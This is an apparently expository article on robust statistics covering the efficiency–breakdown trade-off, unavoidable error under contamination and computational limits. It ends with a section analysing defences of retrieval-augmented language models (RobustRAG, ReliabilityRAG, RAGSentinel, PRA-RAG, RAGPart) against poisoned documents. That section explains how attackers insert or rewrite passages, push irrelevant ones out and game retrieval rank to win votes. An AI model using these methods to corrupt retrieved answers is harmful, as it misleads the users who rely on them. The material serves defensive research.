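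The argument requires a fit that actually lowers the total loss. Lopuhaä (2023), in *Highly Efficient Estimators with High Breakdown Point for Linear Models*, warns that setting the derivative to zero does not guarantee a high breakdown point, because a bad fit may also solve that equation. In small samples, the maximum breakdown point is also below 50%. Salibian-Barrera and Yohai (2006) give it as $(n-p+1)/2n$, which is 40% for $n=20$ readings and $p=5$ coefficients.

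*A Bounded Influence, High Breakdown, Efficient Regression Estimator* (1993) later presented an estimator that combines a high breakdown point with more than 95% efficiency and a bounded influence function. Gervini and Yohai reached 100% by choosing the cutoff from the data. Their method compares the residuals from a robust fit with what a normal distribution predicts and drops only the excess of large ones. Out of 1,000 normal residuals, about 12 should lie beyond 2.5 standard deviations. If 112 do, the method drops roughly the 100 largest and runs least squares on the rest. On clean data the excess shrinks towards nothing as the sample grows, so the estimator approaches least squares but keeps its 50% breakdown point.

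Maronna and Yohai took a more direct route with their distance-constrained likelihood estimator. It starts from an MM-estimate $\hat\theta_0$ and moves towards the least squares estimate $\hat\theta_{LS}$, but only within a set allowance:

$$\hat\theta = t\,\hat\theta_{LS} + (1-t)\,\hat\theta_0, \qquad t = \min\!\left(1, \sqrt{\delta/d}\right).$$

Here $d$ measures the distance between two estimates, and the allowance is $\delta = 0.3\,p/n$. On clean data the two estimates are usually close, so the result is least squares or close to it. Outliers can move $\hat\theta_{LS}$ arbitrarily far, but the final estimate stays within the allowance of the robust estimate.

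### Matching whole distributions

In 1977, Rudolf Beran proposed another way to avoid the trade-off between robustness and efficiency. His minimum Hellinger distance method first estimates the density $g$ of the data, for example with a smoothed histogram. It then picks the model density $f_\theta$ that minimises $\int(\sqrt{f_\theta} - \sqrt{g})^2$, which is the same as maximising the overlap $\int\sqrt{f_\theta\, g}$.

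Suppose that a share $\varepsilon$ of the data sits in a distant clump. The overlap is about $\sqrt{1-\varepsilon}$ if the model fits the good data and at most about $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$ if it fits the clump, so the method still fits the good data as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half. On clean data, $g$ is close to the right $f_\theta$, and small discrepancies affect the estimate almost as they would in maximum likelihood, so the method is fully efficient in large samples.

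This seems to contradict Hampel's trade-off between efficiency and a cap on influence, because a fully efficient estimator of a normal centre must have the same influence function as the mean, which has no cap. Lindsay (1994) resolved this in *Efficiency Versus Robustness* by showing that the influence function is a poor guide to the robustness of such methods. If 1% of the data forms a normal clump ten standard deviations away, the influence function predicts a shift of 0.1 standard deviations. The Hellinger estimate actually shifts by less than a hundred-thousandth of a standard deviation, and the prediction already fails at contamination levels far below 1%.

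In July 2026, Roy, Basu and colleagues (2026), in *Universally Optimal Robustness-Efficiency Tradeoffs for a General Class of Minimum Divergence Estimators*, announced a best possible trade-off for a large family of such methods. Members of the family minimise

$$\frac{\psi\!\left(\int f_\theta^{\alpha+\beta}\right)}{\beta(\alpha+\beta)} + \frac{\psi\!\left(\int g^{\alpha+\beta}\right)}{\alpha(\alpha+\beta)} - \frac{\psi\!\left(\int f_\theta^{\alpha} g^{\beta}\right)}{\alpha\beta},$$

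where $\psi$ is an increasing function, not the pull of an M-estimator. The Hellinger method is the case $\alpha = \beta = 1/2$. For fixed positive $\alpha$ and $\beta$ and a required breakdown point $\varepsilon^*$, their theorem gives the best $\psi$ as

$$\psi(x) = \frac{x^{\phi} - 1}{\phi}, \qquad \phi = -\frac{\log(1+\beta/\alpha)}{\beta\log(1-\varepsilon^*)}.$$

"Best" means the lowest worst-case variance over the possible true distributions, because no $\psi$ is best for all of them. The theorem does not specify how to choose $\alpha$ and $\beta$. It also does not apply to estimating a centre, where $\psi$ makes no difference and Roy and colleagues show that every member of the family has a breakdown point of 50%. The theorem does not limit estimators in general, and Roy and colleagues note that the Hellinger method can combine full efficiency with 50% breakdown.

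The variance formula behind the theorem is also wrong. One of the paper's experiments estimates the scale of a gamma distribution, a skewed distribution of positive numbers. The Fisher information there is 2 per reading, so no well-behaved estimator can have a large-sample variance below $0.5/n$. Yet the results include variances of $0.243/n$ and $0.047/n$. The formula treats one factor, the derivative of $\psi$ at an average over the sample, as a constant, although it varies from sample to sample. The paper's influence function does include this variation, and averaging its square gives about 0.69 instead of 0.047. The corrected figures also undercut the claim of optimality in this example. With $\alpha = \beta = 1$ and a required breakdown point of 5%, the theorem selects $\phi = 13.5$, but $\phi = 7$ has a slightly lower variance (0.67) and a higher guaranteed breakdown point (9%).

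### What efficiency costs instead

Part of the trade-off is bias, as with Huber's estimator. Gervini and Yohai give the maximum bias of three regression estimators, each with a 50% breakdown point. One of them, the τ-estimator, is related to the MM-estimator tuned to 95% efficiency.

| Contamination | Least median of squares (0% efficient) | τ-estimator (95%) | Adaptive cutoff (100%) |
|---|---|---|---|
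| 5% | 0.53 | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| 15% | 1.14 | 1.30 | 1.17 |
| 20% | 1.52 | 1.62 | 1.56 |

The extra bias is modest, and the fully efficient estimator has less of it than the 95% efficient one, though its figures cover only outliers that all sit at one point and may understate its bias. MM-estimators can gain some efficiency without adding bias. According to Maronna and Yohai, with normally distributed explanatory values an MM-estimator tuned to 85% efficiency has the same maximum bias as the S-estimator it starts from. Bias increases only when the estimator is tuned closer to 100% efficiency.

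All these efficiencies are large-sample figures, so small samples are a bigger problem. Maronna and Yohai simulated regressions with five explanatory variables. The first two columns below give the lowest efficiency over five distributions of those variables, and the last gives the largest mean squared error they found with 10% outliers.

| Estimator | Efficiency, 25 readings | Efficiency, 100 readings | Worst squared error, 100 readings |
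|---|---|---|---|
| S-estimator | 31% | 26% | 0.83 |
| MM-estimator tuned to 85% | 65% | 81% | 0.48 |
| Adaptive cutoff | 66% | 86% | 0.43 |
| Distance-constrained likelihood | 84% | 98% | 0.41 |
| Bondell–Stefanski | 95% | Over 99% | 1.45 |

The Bondell–Stefanski estimator, from 2013, also has the maximum breakdown point. It is the most efficient of the five but has by far the largest error under contamination, which fits the folklore that efficiency and robustness conflict. But the S-estimator is worse than the distance-constrained estimator in every column, which means that much of its inefficiency adds no robustness. The comparison may favour the distance-constrained estimator somewhat, since its inventors ran the tests and chose the constant 0.3 after exploratory simulations. With 25 readings and 20% outliers, every method did badly.

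Efficiency also depends on the explanatory values. Take a line through the origin, with 19 readings at $x = 1$ and one at $x = 100$. The distant reading holds 99.8% of the information about the slope, so an estimator that rejects it keeps only 0.2%. Coakley, Mili and Cheniae (1994) found that the efficiency of high-breakdown estimators generally falls as such a point becomes more extreme. Morgenthaler (1991), in *A note on efficient regression estimators with positive breakdown point*, proved that finite-sample efficiency can be arbitrarily low for certain types of these estimators, including one that is fully efficient in large samples.

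*A note on high-breakdown estimators* (Stefanski, 1991) showed that such estimators must also have the exact-fit property, meaning that if enough of the readings lie exactly on one line, the estimate is that line, whatever the other readings are. The proof is short if the estimate also scales with the outcomes. Subtracting the line makes most outcomes zero. Multiplying the remaining ones by any number, however large, must then multiply the estimate by the same number, but a minority of readings cannot make the estimate arbitrarily large, so it must be zero. With coarsely rounded data, enough readings could therefore fall on one line by coincidence and determine the estimate.

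The last drawback is computing time. The loss that an S-estimator minimises has many local minima, so programs usually draw random subsets of $p$ readings, fit each one exactly and improve the most promising fits. This works only if at least one subset contains no outliers. With half the data bad and $p = 5$ coefficients, about 145 subsets give a 99% chance of that. With 20 coefficients it takes nearly five million subsets, or 36 if only a tenth of the data are bad.

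### Theorem and folklore

He (1994), in *Breakdown versus efficiency*, wrote that the conflict "needs to be interpreted with care". The idea that it is a general law for large samples is folklore, and MM-estimators are counterexamples. Hössjer's 33% limit is a theorem about S-estimators in regression with normal errors, and Morgenthaler's theorem covers certain estimators in finite samples with unfavourable explanatory values. Hampel's trade-off also holds, but it concerns the influence of a single reading, and an estimator with unlimited influence in his sense can still withstand contamination of nearly 50%.

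## What loss can no method avoid?

If a tenth of the readings may be bad, no method can guarantee an error below 0.14 standard deviations, even with unlimited data. The median reaches this limit exactly. When there are many unknowns, the limit stays about the same, but the methods known to reach it can take far too long to run.

### Two truths that give the same data

Suppose a balance has normally distributed errors with standard deviation $\sigma$, and an object weighs either $\theta_1$ or a slightly larger $\theta_2$. In both cases, a share $\varepsilon$ of the readings is bad. If the bad readings can give the data the same distribution under either weight, no method can tell the two weights apart. Any estimate must miss at least one of them by at least half the difference between them. Statisticians call this a two-point argument, or Le Cam's method.

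The largest possible gap depends on $f_1$ and $f_2$, the densities of the good readings under the two weights. The good readings contribute $(1-\varepsilon)f_1$ in one case and $(1-\varepsilon)f_2$ in the other. A distribution that fits both cases must have a density at least as high as both curves everywhere, and the lowest such curve is $(1-\varepsilon)\max(f_1, f_2)$. Bad readings can make up the rest in each case if the area under this curve is at most 1.

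The area under $\max(f_1, f_2)$ is $1 + TV$. Here $TV$ is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any event. The condition is therefore

$$(1-\varepsilon)(1+TV) \le 1, \qquad\text{or}\qquad TV \le \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}.$$

For two normal distributions whose centres are $\Delta$ apart, $TV = 2\Phi(\Delta/2\sigma) - 1$. Solving for $\Delta$ gives the largest gap that bad readings can hide:

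$$\Delta = 2\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}\!\left(\frac{1}{2(1-\varepsilon)}\right),$$

where $\Phi^{-1}(q)$ is the point below which a share $q$ of standard normal readings lie. For $\varepsilon = 0.1$ the gap is $0.28\sigma$, so an error of $0.14\sigma$ is unavoidable. If the balance has a standard deviation of 0.2 grams, weights of 9.972 and 10.028 grams can produce identical data.

If the lower weight is the true one, the bad readings in this construction lie 1.4 standard deviations above it on average, and fewer than 2% of them are more than three standard deviations away. A rule that rejects outliers would therefore keep nearly all of them.

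*Short course on robust statistics* shows that the median attains the limit. When all the bad readings are far out on one side, the median settles at the point $b$ where $(1-\varepsilon)\Phi(b/\sigma) = 1/2$, and $b$ is half of $\Delta$. For small $\varepsilon$ this error is about $1.25\,\varepsilon\sigma$, and 1.25 is also the lowest possible cap on the influence of a single reading.

More data cannot lower this floor. The sampling error of the mean on clean data is $\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, which falls to $0.14\sigma$ at about 51 readings. An estimator with that sampling error and a bias of $0.14\sigma$ would typically be off by $0.20\sigma$ with 51 readings, $0.15\sigma$ with 500 and $0.14\sigma$ with a million. With 1% contamination the floor is only $0.013\sigma$, and the sampling error takes about 6,200 readings to fall that far.

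The floor describes the worst case, and milder contamination can do less harm. Klooster and Nielsen prove that the biweight's error vanishes if the good readings are a large enough majority and the nearest bad reading moves ever further out as the sample grows. A defender can't rely on this result, because an attacker can place bad readings closer in, where they are harder to spot.

### Many unknowns at once

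Now suppose each reading is a list of $d$ numbers and we want to estimate the centre of the whole cloud. Chen, Gao and Ren (2015), in *Robust Covariance and Scatter Matrix Estimation under Huber's Contamination Model*, proved that the best guaranteed error for normal data is of the order

$$\sigma\left(\sqrt{\frac{d}{n}} + \varepsilon\right).$$

The formula leaves out constant factors. Its first term is the ordinary sampling error, which grows with the number of unknowns $d$ and shrinks with the number of readings $n$. The second term comes from the two-point argument and does not depend on $d$, because the total variation distance between two such normal distributions depends only on how far apart their centres are.

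Contamination therefore adds little error as long as $\varepsilon$ is below about $\sqrt{d/n}$. With 100 unknowns and 10,000 readings, that limit is about 1,000 bad readings. The limit is higher for problems with more unknowns, but only because their estimates are less accurate to begin with.

The same reasoning applies well beyond estimating a centre. Chen and colleagues show that the unavoidable error is at least of the order

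$$\max\{M(0),\; \omega(\varepsilon)\},$$

where $M(0)$ is the best error on clean data and $\omega(\varepsilon)$ is the largest distance between two truths whose good data are within $\varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ of each other in total variation. They call $\omega(\varepsilon)$ the price of robustness. *A General Decision Theory for Huber's ε-Contamination Model* (2015) constructs a general estimator that attains the best rate when the error is itself a total variation distance. A version of the two-point argument also limits filters that judge one message at a time.

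The unavoidable error is larger when we know less about the good data. According to *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* (2026), the best error for log-concave data is of the order $\varepsilon\log(1/\varepsilon)$ instead of $\varepsilon$. Log-concave distributions, which include the normal distribution, have a single hump and tails no heavier than exponential. Heavier tails make bad readings harder to distinguish from good ones.

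### An opponent who sees the data first

In Huber's model the opponent chooses the distribution of the bad readings before anyone draws the data. The opponent may know the estimator and the true value, but not how the good readings will turn out. An adaptive opponent sees the good readings first, then chooses which to replace and with what. The opponent in *Minimax Rates for Robust Gaussian Mean Estimation Near the Breakdown Point* (Peng and Neykov, 2026) knows the true value, the clean data and the estimator.

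Replacing readings does more harm than adding them, because the opponent can delete good readings from one side and put bad ones on the other. Two true distributions can now produce the same data if their total variation distance is at most $2\varepsilon$, because the opponent can move each one halfway towards the other. The unavoidable error becomes $\sigma\Phi^{-1}(1/2 + \varepsilon)$.

| Contamination fraction | Unavoidable error, contamination fixed in advance | Unavoidable error, contamination chosen after seeing the data |
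|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.013σ | 0.025σ |
| 5% | 0.07σ | 0.13σ |
| 10% | 0.14σ | 0.25σ |
| 25% | 0.43σ | 0.67σ |
| 40% | 0.97σ | 1.28σ |
| 49% | 2.06σ | 2.33σ |

The median reaches the limit in both columns. An opponent who replaces 100 of 1,000 readings can push the median no further than the 600th smallest original reading, which lies $0.25\sigma$ above the centre in a large normal sample. This holds even if the opponent knows we are using the median.

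Adaptivity thus at most doubles the unavoidable loss in this problem, and the strongest guarantees in robust statistics already allow for it. Adaptivity can matter much more in regression. In *Robust Regression with Adaptive Contamination in Response*, Diakonikolas, Gao and colleagues (2026) study data whose explanatory values are all correct but whose outcomes may be bad. They call the contamination oblivious if the bad errors are independent of the explanatory values, and adaptive if the errors may depend on those values.

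Oblivious contamination leaves no floor. The error is of the order $\sigma\sqrt{d/n}/(1-\varepsilon)$, so with enough data it falls to zero even if most outcomes are bad. Adaptive contamination leaves an error of the order

$$\frac{\sigma\varepsilon}{\sqrt{\log(n\varepsilon^2/d + e)}}$$

on top of the sampling error. This also falls to zero, which corrected an earlier proof that claimed a fixed floor of order $\sigma\varepsilon$. The best estimator relies on readings with large explanatory values, where a given error in the outcome changes the slope least. But the improvement is very slow: increasing $n\varepsilon^2/d$ from ten thousand to a hundred million reduces the extra error by only 29%.

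### When half the data are bad

At $\varepsilon = 1/2$ the condition $TV \le \varepsilon/(1-\varepsilon)$ becomes $TV \le 1$, which any two distributions satisfy. Bad readings can then make any two true distributions indistinguishable. If five weighings give about 10 grams and five give about 1000, the object may weigh 10 grams with five bad readings near 1000, or the reverse. No estimator can reliably separate these cases, because both explanations fit the data equally well.

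The floor rises slowly as the contamination $\varepsilon$ approaches one half. It is only about two standard deviations at 49%. Peng and Neykov show that its square grows like the logarithm of $1/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The loss of usable data is more serious. Roughly, each bad reading can cancel a good one, so $n$ readings provide no more information than about $n(1-2\varepsilon)$ clean ones. A thousand readings with 490 bad ones provide about as much information as 20 clean ones, up to a constant factor.

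To go beyond one half, we need information from outside the data or some restriction on the opponent. Knowing that the answer lies in a certain range, for example, caps the error at the width of that range. But Peng and Neykov find that knowing that most of the $d$ coordinates are zero reduces only the sampling error and leaves the floor unchanged.

List-decodable estimation returns a short list of candidates and guarantees only that one of them is close to the truth. Suppose 30% of the readings are good, and the data form three equally large clusters with a few stray readings between them. Any of the clusters could be the good one, so the list needs at least three entries. In general, if a share $\alpha$ of the data is good, the list needs at least about $1/\alpha$ candidates to cover every such case. One trustworthy measurement may then be enough to choose among the candidates.

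Diakonikolas, Kane and Pittas (2026) use such a list as a first step in *High-Dimensional Gaussian Mean Estimation under Realizable Contamination*. Their opponent cannot invent readings but can remove each one with a probability of up to $\varepsilon$ that depends on its value. Because of this restriction, the error can fall to zero even when $\varepsilon$ is above one half, and the method can compare the candidates on the list and select one that is about as good as the best.

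### What a computer can find in reasonable time

The results so far ignore computing time. Chen and colleagues attained the best rate with Tukey's median, which is the point with the greatest depth. A point's depth is the smallest share of readings on either side of any flat boundary through it. In one dimension, Tukey's median is the ordinary median. In many dimensions there are too many boundaries to check, and Acharya and colleagues describe the problem as NP-hard, meaning that an efficient algorithm for it would yield one for a huge class of problems thought to be intractable. Chen and colleagues consider their depth-based estimators of covariance practical only up to about ten dimensions.

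A quick alternative is to take the median of each coordinate separately. It has a 50% breakdown point and the best possible rate on clean data, but its error under contamination grows with the number of coordinates, $d$. The same bad readings can shift every coordinate by $0.14\sigma$ at once, for a total error of $0.14\sigma\sqrt{d}$, which is $1.4\sigma$ for 100 coordinates and $14\sigma$ for 10,000.

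Until 2016, every known polynomial-time estimator had an error of this order, $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}$. (Polynomial time, the usual definition of efficient, means that the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.) *Statistical Query Lower Bounds for Robust Estimation of High-Dimensional Gaussians* (Diakonikolas, Kane and Stewart, 2016) describes the two breakthroughs of that year. One reduced the error to the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log d}$, and the other to the order of $\varepsilon\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$, which does not depend on the dimension.

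The algorithm with the smaller error is a filter. It works because bad readings can't move the mean far without also increasing the variance. Suppose the good readings have a standard deviation of 1 in every direction, and a tenth of all readings are bad. To move the mean by 1, the bad readings must lie an average of 10 away from the mean of the good ones, which raises the variance in that direction from 1 to at least 9.9. A computer can find the direction of greatest variance quickly, even in thousands of dimensions. The filter removes readings that lie far out in that direction and repeats the process until no direction has suspiciously high variance. It then uses the mean of the remaining readings as the estimate.

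This leaves a gap of a factor of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}$ between what the filter guarantees and what is possible in principle. The factor is about 1.5 at 10% contamination and 2.1 at 1%, so it is small in practice. A proof that no polynomial-time algorithm can close the gap would prove that P ≠ NP, so researchers look for evidence about restricted types of algorithm instead.

Statistical query algorithms are one such type, with no access to individual readings. They use only averages of chosen functions of the data, each accurate to within some tolerance. Many standard methods, including the filter, are of this type. Diakonikolas and colleagues proved that no efficient statistical query algorithm can do substantially better than the filter. Their opponent shifts the centre in one hidden direction but adjusts the data so that the mean, the variance and many higher moments still match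 those of unshifted data. An algorithm must then either try an enormous number of directions or measure some averages with extreme precision. *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) confirms that the bound is tight.

A larger gap appears when only $k$ of the $d$ coordinates of the centre differ from zero. On clean data, a simple method can find the centre from about $k\log d$ readings. With a little contamination, that many readings are still enough if computing time is unlimited, but known computationally efficient methods need about $k^2\log d$, which is roughly fifty times as much data for $k = 50$. Diakonikolas and colleagues give evidence that efficient methods cannot avoid this increase.

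The gain in regression with correct explanatory values may also be unattainable in practice. The best estimator must search every direction. Diakonikolas and colleagues show that any statistical query algorithm that improves on an error of order $\sigma\varepsilon$ needs exponentially many queries or exponentially fine precision. For mean estimation with missing data, *High-dimensional estimation with missing data* (2026) finds that such algorithms need roughly $d^{1/\rho^2}$ readings to reach an error of $\rho$. With $d = 100$ and $\rho = 0.5$, this is about a hundred million readings.

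Some problems have no such gap. For linear regression under Huber's model, with normally distributed explanatory variables of known covariance, an algorithm attains the optimal error in nearly linear time. Acharya and colleagues attribute a factor of $\sqrt{d}$ in their bounds for judge panels to a gap of this kind, but the filter already avoids that factor in large normal samples. Log-concave data are an intermediate case, for which *On the SoS Certifiability of Log-Concave Distributions* gives an algorithm with the optimal error in quasi-polynomial time, which grows faster than any fixed power but much more slowly than an exponential.

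### Did the results of 2026 close these gaps?

Results from 2026 weakened one argument for the gaps but did not close the gaps. The argument concerns tests that use low-degree polynomials in the data. In 2018 Samuel Hopkins conjectured that if all such tests fail on a problem that is sufficiently symmetric and tolerates some noise, every efficient algorithm fails too. *The Quasi-Polynomial Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (2025) refuted a version of this for somewhat slower algorithms. *The Polynomial-Time Low-Degree Conjecture is False* (Mao, 2026) then disproved the standard version.

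Mao constructed a family of random networks that low-degree tests cannot distinguish from purely random ones. But an algorithm that computes the rank of a matrix can distinguish them in time proportional to the size of the input, even after a small share of the links has changed at random. The networks have a hidden algebraic structure that ordinary statistical problems may lack, but Mao also cites an earlier counterexample from robust statistics. It concerns robust subspace recovery, which means finding a plane or similar flat surface near which the good readings lie.

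The statistical query bounds are theorems about one type of algorithm, so they do not depend on the conjecture, but they have a similar weakness because algebraic methods such as Gaussian elimination can fall outside that type. Many researchers still find low-degree failures persuasive. *Analysis of Polynomial Threshold Functions on Random Regular Graphs* (2026), published a month after Mao's paper, treats them as convincing evidence of hardness. This view seems reasonable for estimating a contaminated normal mean, where no comparable hidden structure is known.

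OpenAI's release of AI-generated proofs in October 2026 did not settle the matter either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026) lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science, including a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, but none of the titles concerns robust estimation. The Unique Games proof shows that certain problems are hard for worst-case inputs. In robust estimation most of the input is random, and worst-case hardness results have been difficult to transfer to such problems.

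## What does a language model lose when it takes a vote over retrieved documents?

Voting over retrieved documents usually reduces a language model's accuracy only slightly on questions that a single document can answer, and sometimes raises it by a few points. It does more harm to long answers. It also often harms answers that need facts from two documents, because a voting system reads each document on its own. The protection is weaker than one would expect from the number of documents, since only documents that contain the answer can outvote an attacker's.

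### How RobustRAG counts votes

RobustRAG, which Xiang and colleagues built, divides the retrieved passages into groups, by default ten groups of one passage each. The model answers the question from each group separately, or replies that it doesn't know, and RobustRAG then combines the answers. A malicious passage can spoil only the answer from its own group.

For multiple-choice questions, combining the answers just means counting votes. Free text is harder, because "Mount Everest" and "Everest is the highest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways of dealing with this:

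- **Keywords.** The program extracts the keywords from each answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the frequent keywords and has the model answer the question from those alone, without the passages. The model gets the keywords in alphabetical order, so it can't tell which were the most common.
- **Next-token probabilities.** The model writes one answer, token by token. At each step it works out the probabilities of the next token from each passage separately, and the program adds them up and picks the token with the highest total.

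An answer can add at most one to a keyword's count, however often it repeats the word, and a passage can add at most one to a token's total. Huber's estimator similarly limits how much an outlying observation can affect the estimate.

The cap makes it possible to prove that some answers are safe. If an attacker can insert $k'$ passages, those passages can add at most $k'$ votes to the runner-up in a multiple-choice vote, so the winner is safe if it leads by more than $k'$ votes among the remaining good passages. The same test works for token totals. For keywords, the program lists every set of keywords the attacker could produce and checks the model's answer to each. Certified accuracy is the share of questions whose correct answer passes the test, and it holds even against attackers who know the whole system.

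The table gives results for the keyword method with one malicious passage in ten. For biographies, it gives a quality score out of 100 instead of accuracy.

| Task and model | Undefended, no attack | RobustRAG, no attack | RobustRAG, certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealtimeQA, Mistral-7B | 69 | 71 | 38 |
| RealtimeQA, Llama-2-7B | 61 | 64 | 34 |
| RealtimeQA, GPT-3.5 | 65 | 56 | 38 |
| Natural Questions, Llama-2-7B | 57 | 56 | 31 |
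| Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 | 59 | 54 | 37 |
| Biographies, Mistral-7B | 78 | 65 | 47 |
| Biographies, GPT-3.5 | 77 | 59 | 24 |

The gain from 69% to 71% is only two questions, because each question set had 100. An accuracy near 70% on 100 questions has a standard error of almost five points, so most of the short-answer differences could be chance. The nine-point loss for GPT-3.5 is less likely to be chance, and the losses on biographies are clearly real. A biography contains many facts, and a short list of keywords leaves most of them out.

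Certified accuracy is a lower bound, and real attacks did much less damage. Mistral-7B with the keyword method still answered 72% of RealtimeQA questions correctly under both prompt injection and planted false text, while the undefended system fell to 5% and 16%. (The scoring was generous, since an answer counted as correct if the right phrase appeared anywhere in it.)

RobustRAG also has settings that trade clean performance for protection, much as Huber's $k$ does. When two tokens have similar totals, the program can fall back on the token the model would have written with no documents, which no attacker can influence. Making it fall back more readily lowered the clean score for Mistral-7B's biographies from 71 to 63 and raised the certified score from about 46 to 51. Larger groups of passages have the opposite effect. Groups of three eliminated the token method's seven-point loss on RealtimeQA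 but lowered the certified accuracy, because one malicious passage then spoils a larger share of the votes.

The keyword certificates may be somewhat too high. With ten passages and the usual settings, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers. If only five passages produce an answer, one appearance is enough, so a single malicious passage can get any keyword kept. The published certification procedure does not account for this, because it includes only keywords from the good passages' answers. If the code behind the results does the same, some of the answers it certified are not safe.

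### Only useful documents count

Suppose a search returns ten passages, of which three contain the answer and seven are harmless but irrelevant. The model's output for each of the seven is "I don't know", which isn't counted as a vote. An attacker who inserts three passages pushes the three lowest-ranked ones off the list. If those were irrelevant, the vote is three against three, although only 30% of the passages are malicious. The one-half limit still applies, but only to the passages that produce a counted vote.

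Replacing passages does more damage than adding them, as it did for readings. If the attacker can rewrite two of the three useful passages, the false answer wins the vote two to one, even though only 20% of all the passages are malicious. Xiang and colleagues measured the difference for an attacker who controls a single passage. When the attacker could rewrite any one passage instead of only inserting one, certified accuracy on multiple-choice questions fell from 71% to 59%, and the token method's accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 29% to 13%.

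Three useful passages in ten is realistic. In *ReliabilityRAG*, Shen, Imana and colleagues (2025) measured the share of documents Google returned for standard test questions that contained the correct answer word for word. The average was 26% for RealtimeQA, 31% for Natural Questions and 19% for TriviaQA. These figures miss documents that phrase the answer differently, but they suggest that two or three malicious passages would often be enough to tie the vote.

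Certified accuracy falls as the attacker's budget grows. On multiple-choice questions it was 71% with one malicious passage in ten, still above 50% with three, and zero with five. Retrieving more passages helps only if the extra ones are useful, and Xiang and colleagues found little improvement beyond ten. A vote can also go wrong without an attacker if the correct document is in the minority.

### Removing documents instead of counting answers

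Most later defences try to identify the malicious documents, remove them and let the model read the rest together. This preserves more of the detail that a long answer needs.

Like RobustRAG, ReliabilityRAG first has the model answer from each document separately. It drops the documents that produce no answer. A second model then compares every pair of answers and marks the pairs that contradict each other. ReliabilityRAG keeps the largest set of documents whose answers don't contradict each other. If documents 1, 2 and 4 support Everest and documents 3 and 5 support Mount Fuji, it keeps 1, 2 and 4. When two sets are equally large, it keeps the one with the higher-ranked documents. The first model then writes the final answer from all the documents in that set.

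The difference is clearest on biographies. With GPT-4o-mini, Shen and colleagues measured a clean score of 81 for the undefended system, 80 for ReliabilityRAG and 61 for RobustRAG. On RealtimeQA the three systems answered 77%, 76% and 71% of questions correctly.

With ten documents, a computer can check all 1,024 possible sets in milliseconds, but with fifty there are far too many to check. A second version of ReliabilityRAG therefore draws 20 random pairs of documents, favouring high ranks. The model answers from each pair, and the method then looks for the largest consistent set of pairs. The top document has about a 10% chance of being picked at each draw, and the fiftieth has less than 0.1%. As a result, the attack success rate with Mistral-7B on RealtimeQA was about 22% when the malicious document ranked first and 1% when it ranked last.

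Using rank this way is like knowing beforehand that some readings come from better instruments. It makes malicious documents nearly harmless when they rank low, but more damaging when they reach the top. In one test with a malicious top document, the rank-based method's accuracy fell from 72% to 54%, while RobustRAG's fell only from 51% to 48%. Xiang and colleagues avoid using rank because attackers can manipulate it. Shen and colleagues reply that search engine developers have spent two decades making manipulation difficult. That is a fair argument for web search, but a company's internal document store may have no such defences.

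*RAGSentinel* (Quan, Gao and colleagues, 2026) never asks the language model for separate answers. It uses an encoder, a separate model that turns text into a long list of numbers, and records how much each document shifts those numbers when the encoder processes it together with the question. It shrinks unusually large shifts and subtracts the average shift, which mostly reflects the topic. It then finds the geometric median of the results, a version of the median for many dimensions, and scores each document by its distance from that centre and from its nearest neighbours. The language model gets at most the five best-scoring documents out of ten.

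This discards half the documents even when all of them are good. Discarding half the data made least trimmed squares very inefficient, but the loss here is smaller because documents often repeat one another. Across three data sets, RAGSentinel lost 0 to 5 points of clean accuracy with Mistral-7B and 7 to 15 points with Llama-3.1-8B. The Llama losses are hard to reconcile with the paper's description of the loss as negligible.

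*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) turns each of eight documents into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the document's meaning, and forms all 56 possible combinations of three. It then finds the smallest ball that contains more than half of the combinations and selects the combination at the centre. The language model works from a weighted average of that combination's three embeddings.

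RAGPart acts earlier, during the search. In *RAGPart & RAGMask*, Pathmanathan, Panaitescu-Liess and colleagues (2025) consider attackers who add words to an irrelevant document so that the search program ranks it highly. RAGPart splits every document into fragments and averages the embeddings of different combinations of fragments. It runs a search with each set of averages and keeps the documents that come up most often. The averaging dilutes the effect of words planted in one fragment. But RAGPart can't identify a false document that is relevant throughout, because such a document can match the question as closely as a true one.

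The table compares the five defences, using results for Mistral-7B where a paper measured answers.

| Defence | Clean accuracy, undefended and defended | Attack success with the defence | Main assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| RobustRAG, keywords | 69% and 71% (RealtimeQA) | 15% | Useful passages outnumber malicious ones, and each is enough to answer the question |
| ReliabilityRAG, 50 documents | 67% and 72% (RealtimeQA) | 22% at rank 1, 1% at rank 50 | The checker notices contradictions, and attackers seldom reach the top ranks |
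| RAGSentinel | 71% and 69% (Natural Questions) | 4% | Most documents are good, the encoder separates good from bad, and the attacker can't query it |
| PRA-RAG | 61% and 60% (Natural Questions) | 1% | Most combinations are clean, and their embeddings lie apart from the others |
| RAGPart | Not measured (tests counted retrieved documents) | Not measured for answers | Planted words affect only a few fragments of a document |

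The rows can't be ranked fairly, because the attacks, search programs and questions differed. Results can vary widely between papers even for the same defence. On Natural Questions with Mistral-7B, Quan and colleagues found that RobustRAG lowered clean accuracy from 71% to 64%, while Tan and colleagues found that it raised it from 61% to 67%. A loss of two or three points in one of these papers is therefore weak evidence about a defence's effect on clean accuracy.

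A low attack success rate can also hide a loss of accuracy, since it measures only how often the model gives the answer the attacker wanted. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that need more than one document, attacks on PRA-RAG with Mistral-7B succeeded only 3% of the time, but accuracy under attack was 37%. Tan and colleagues give the clean accuracy as 49% in one table and 38% in another, so the attack lowered accuracy by either twelve percentage points or one.

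### What the guarantees assume

In the two-point argument, the bad readings were harmful because they looked like good ones. A theorem that assumes a visible gap between good and bad documents does not cover this case.

Quan and colleagues prove that RAGSentinel removes every malicious document if good documents are in the majority, resemble one another and lie far enough from the malicious ones. They acknowledge that this guarantee doesn't cover every false document. But the theorem requires much more separation than their description suggests.

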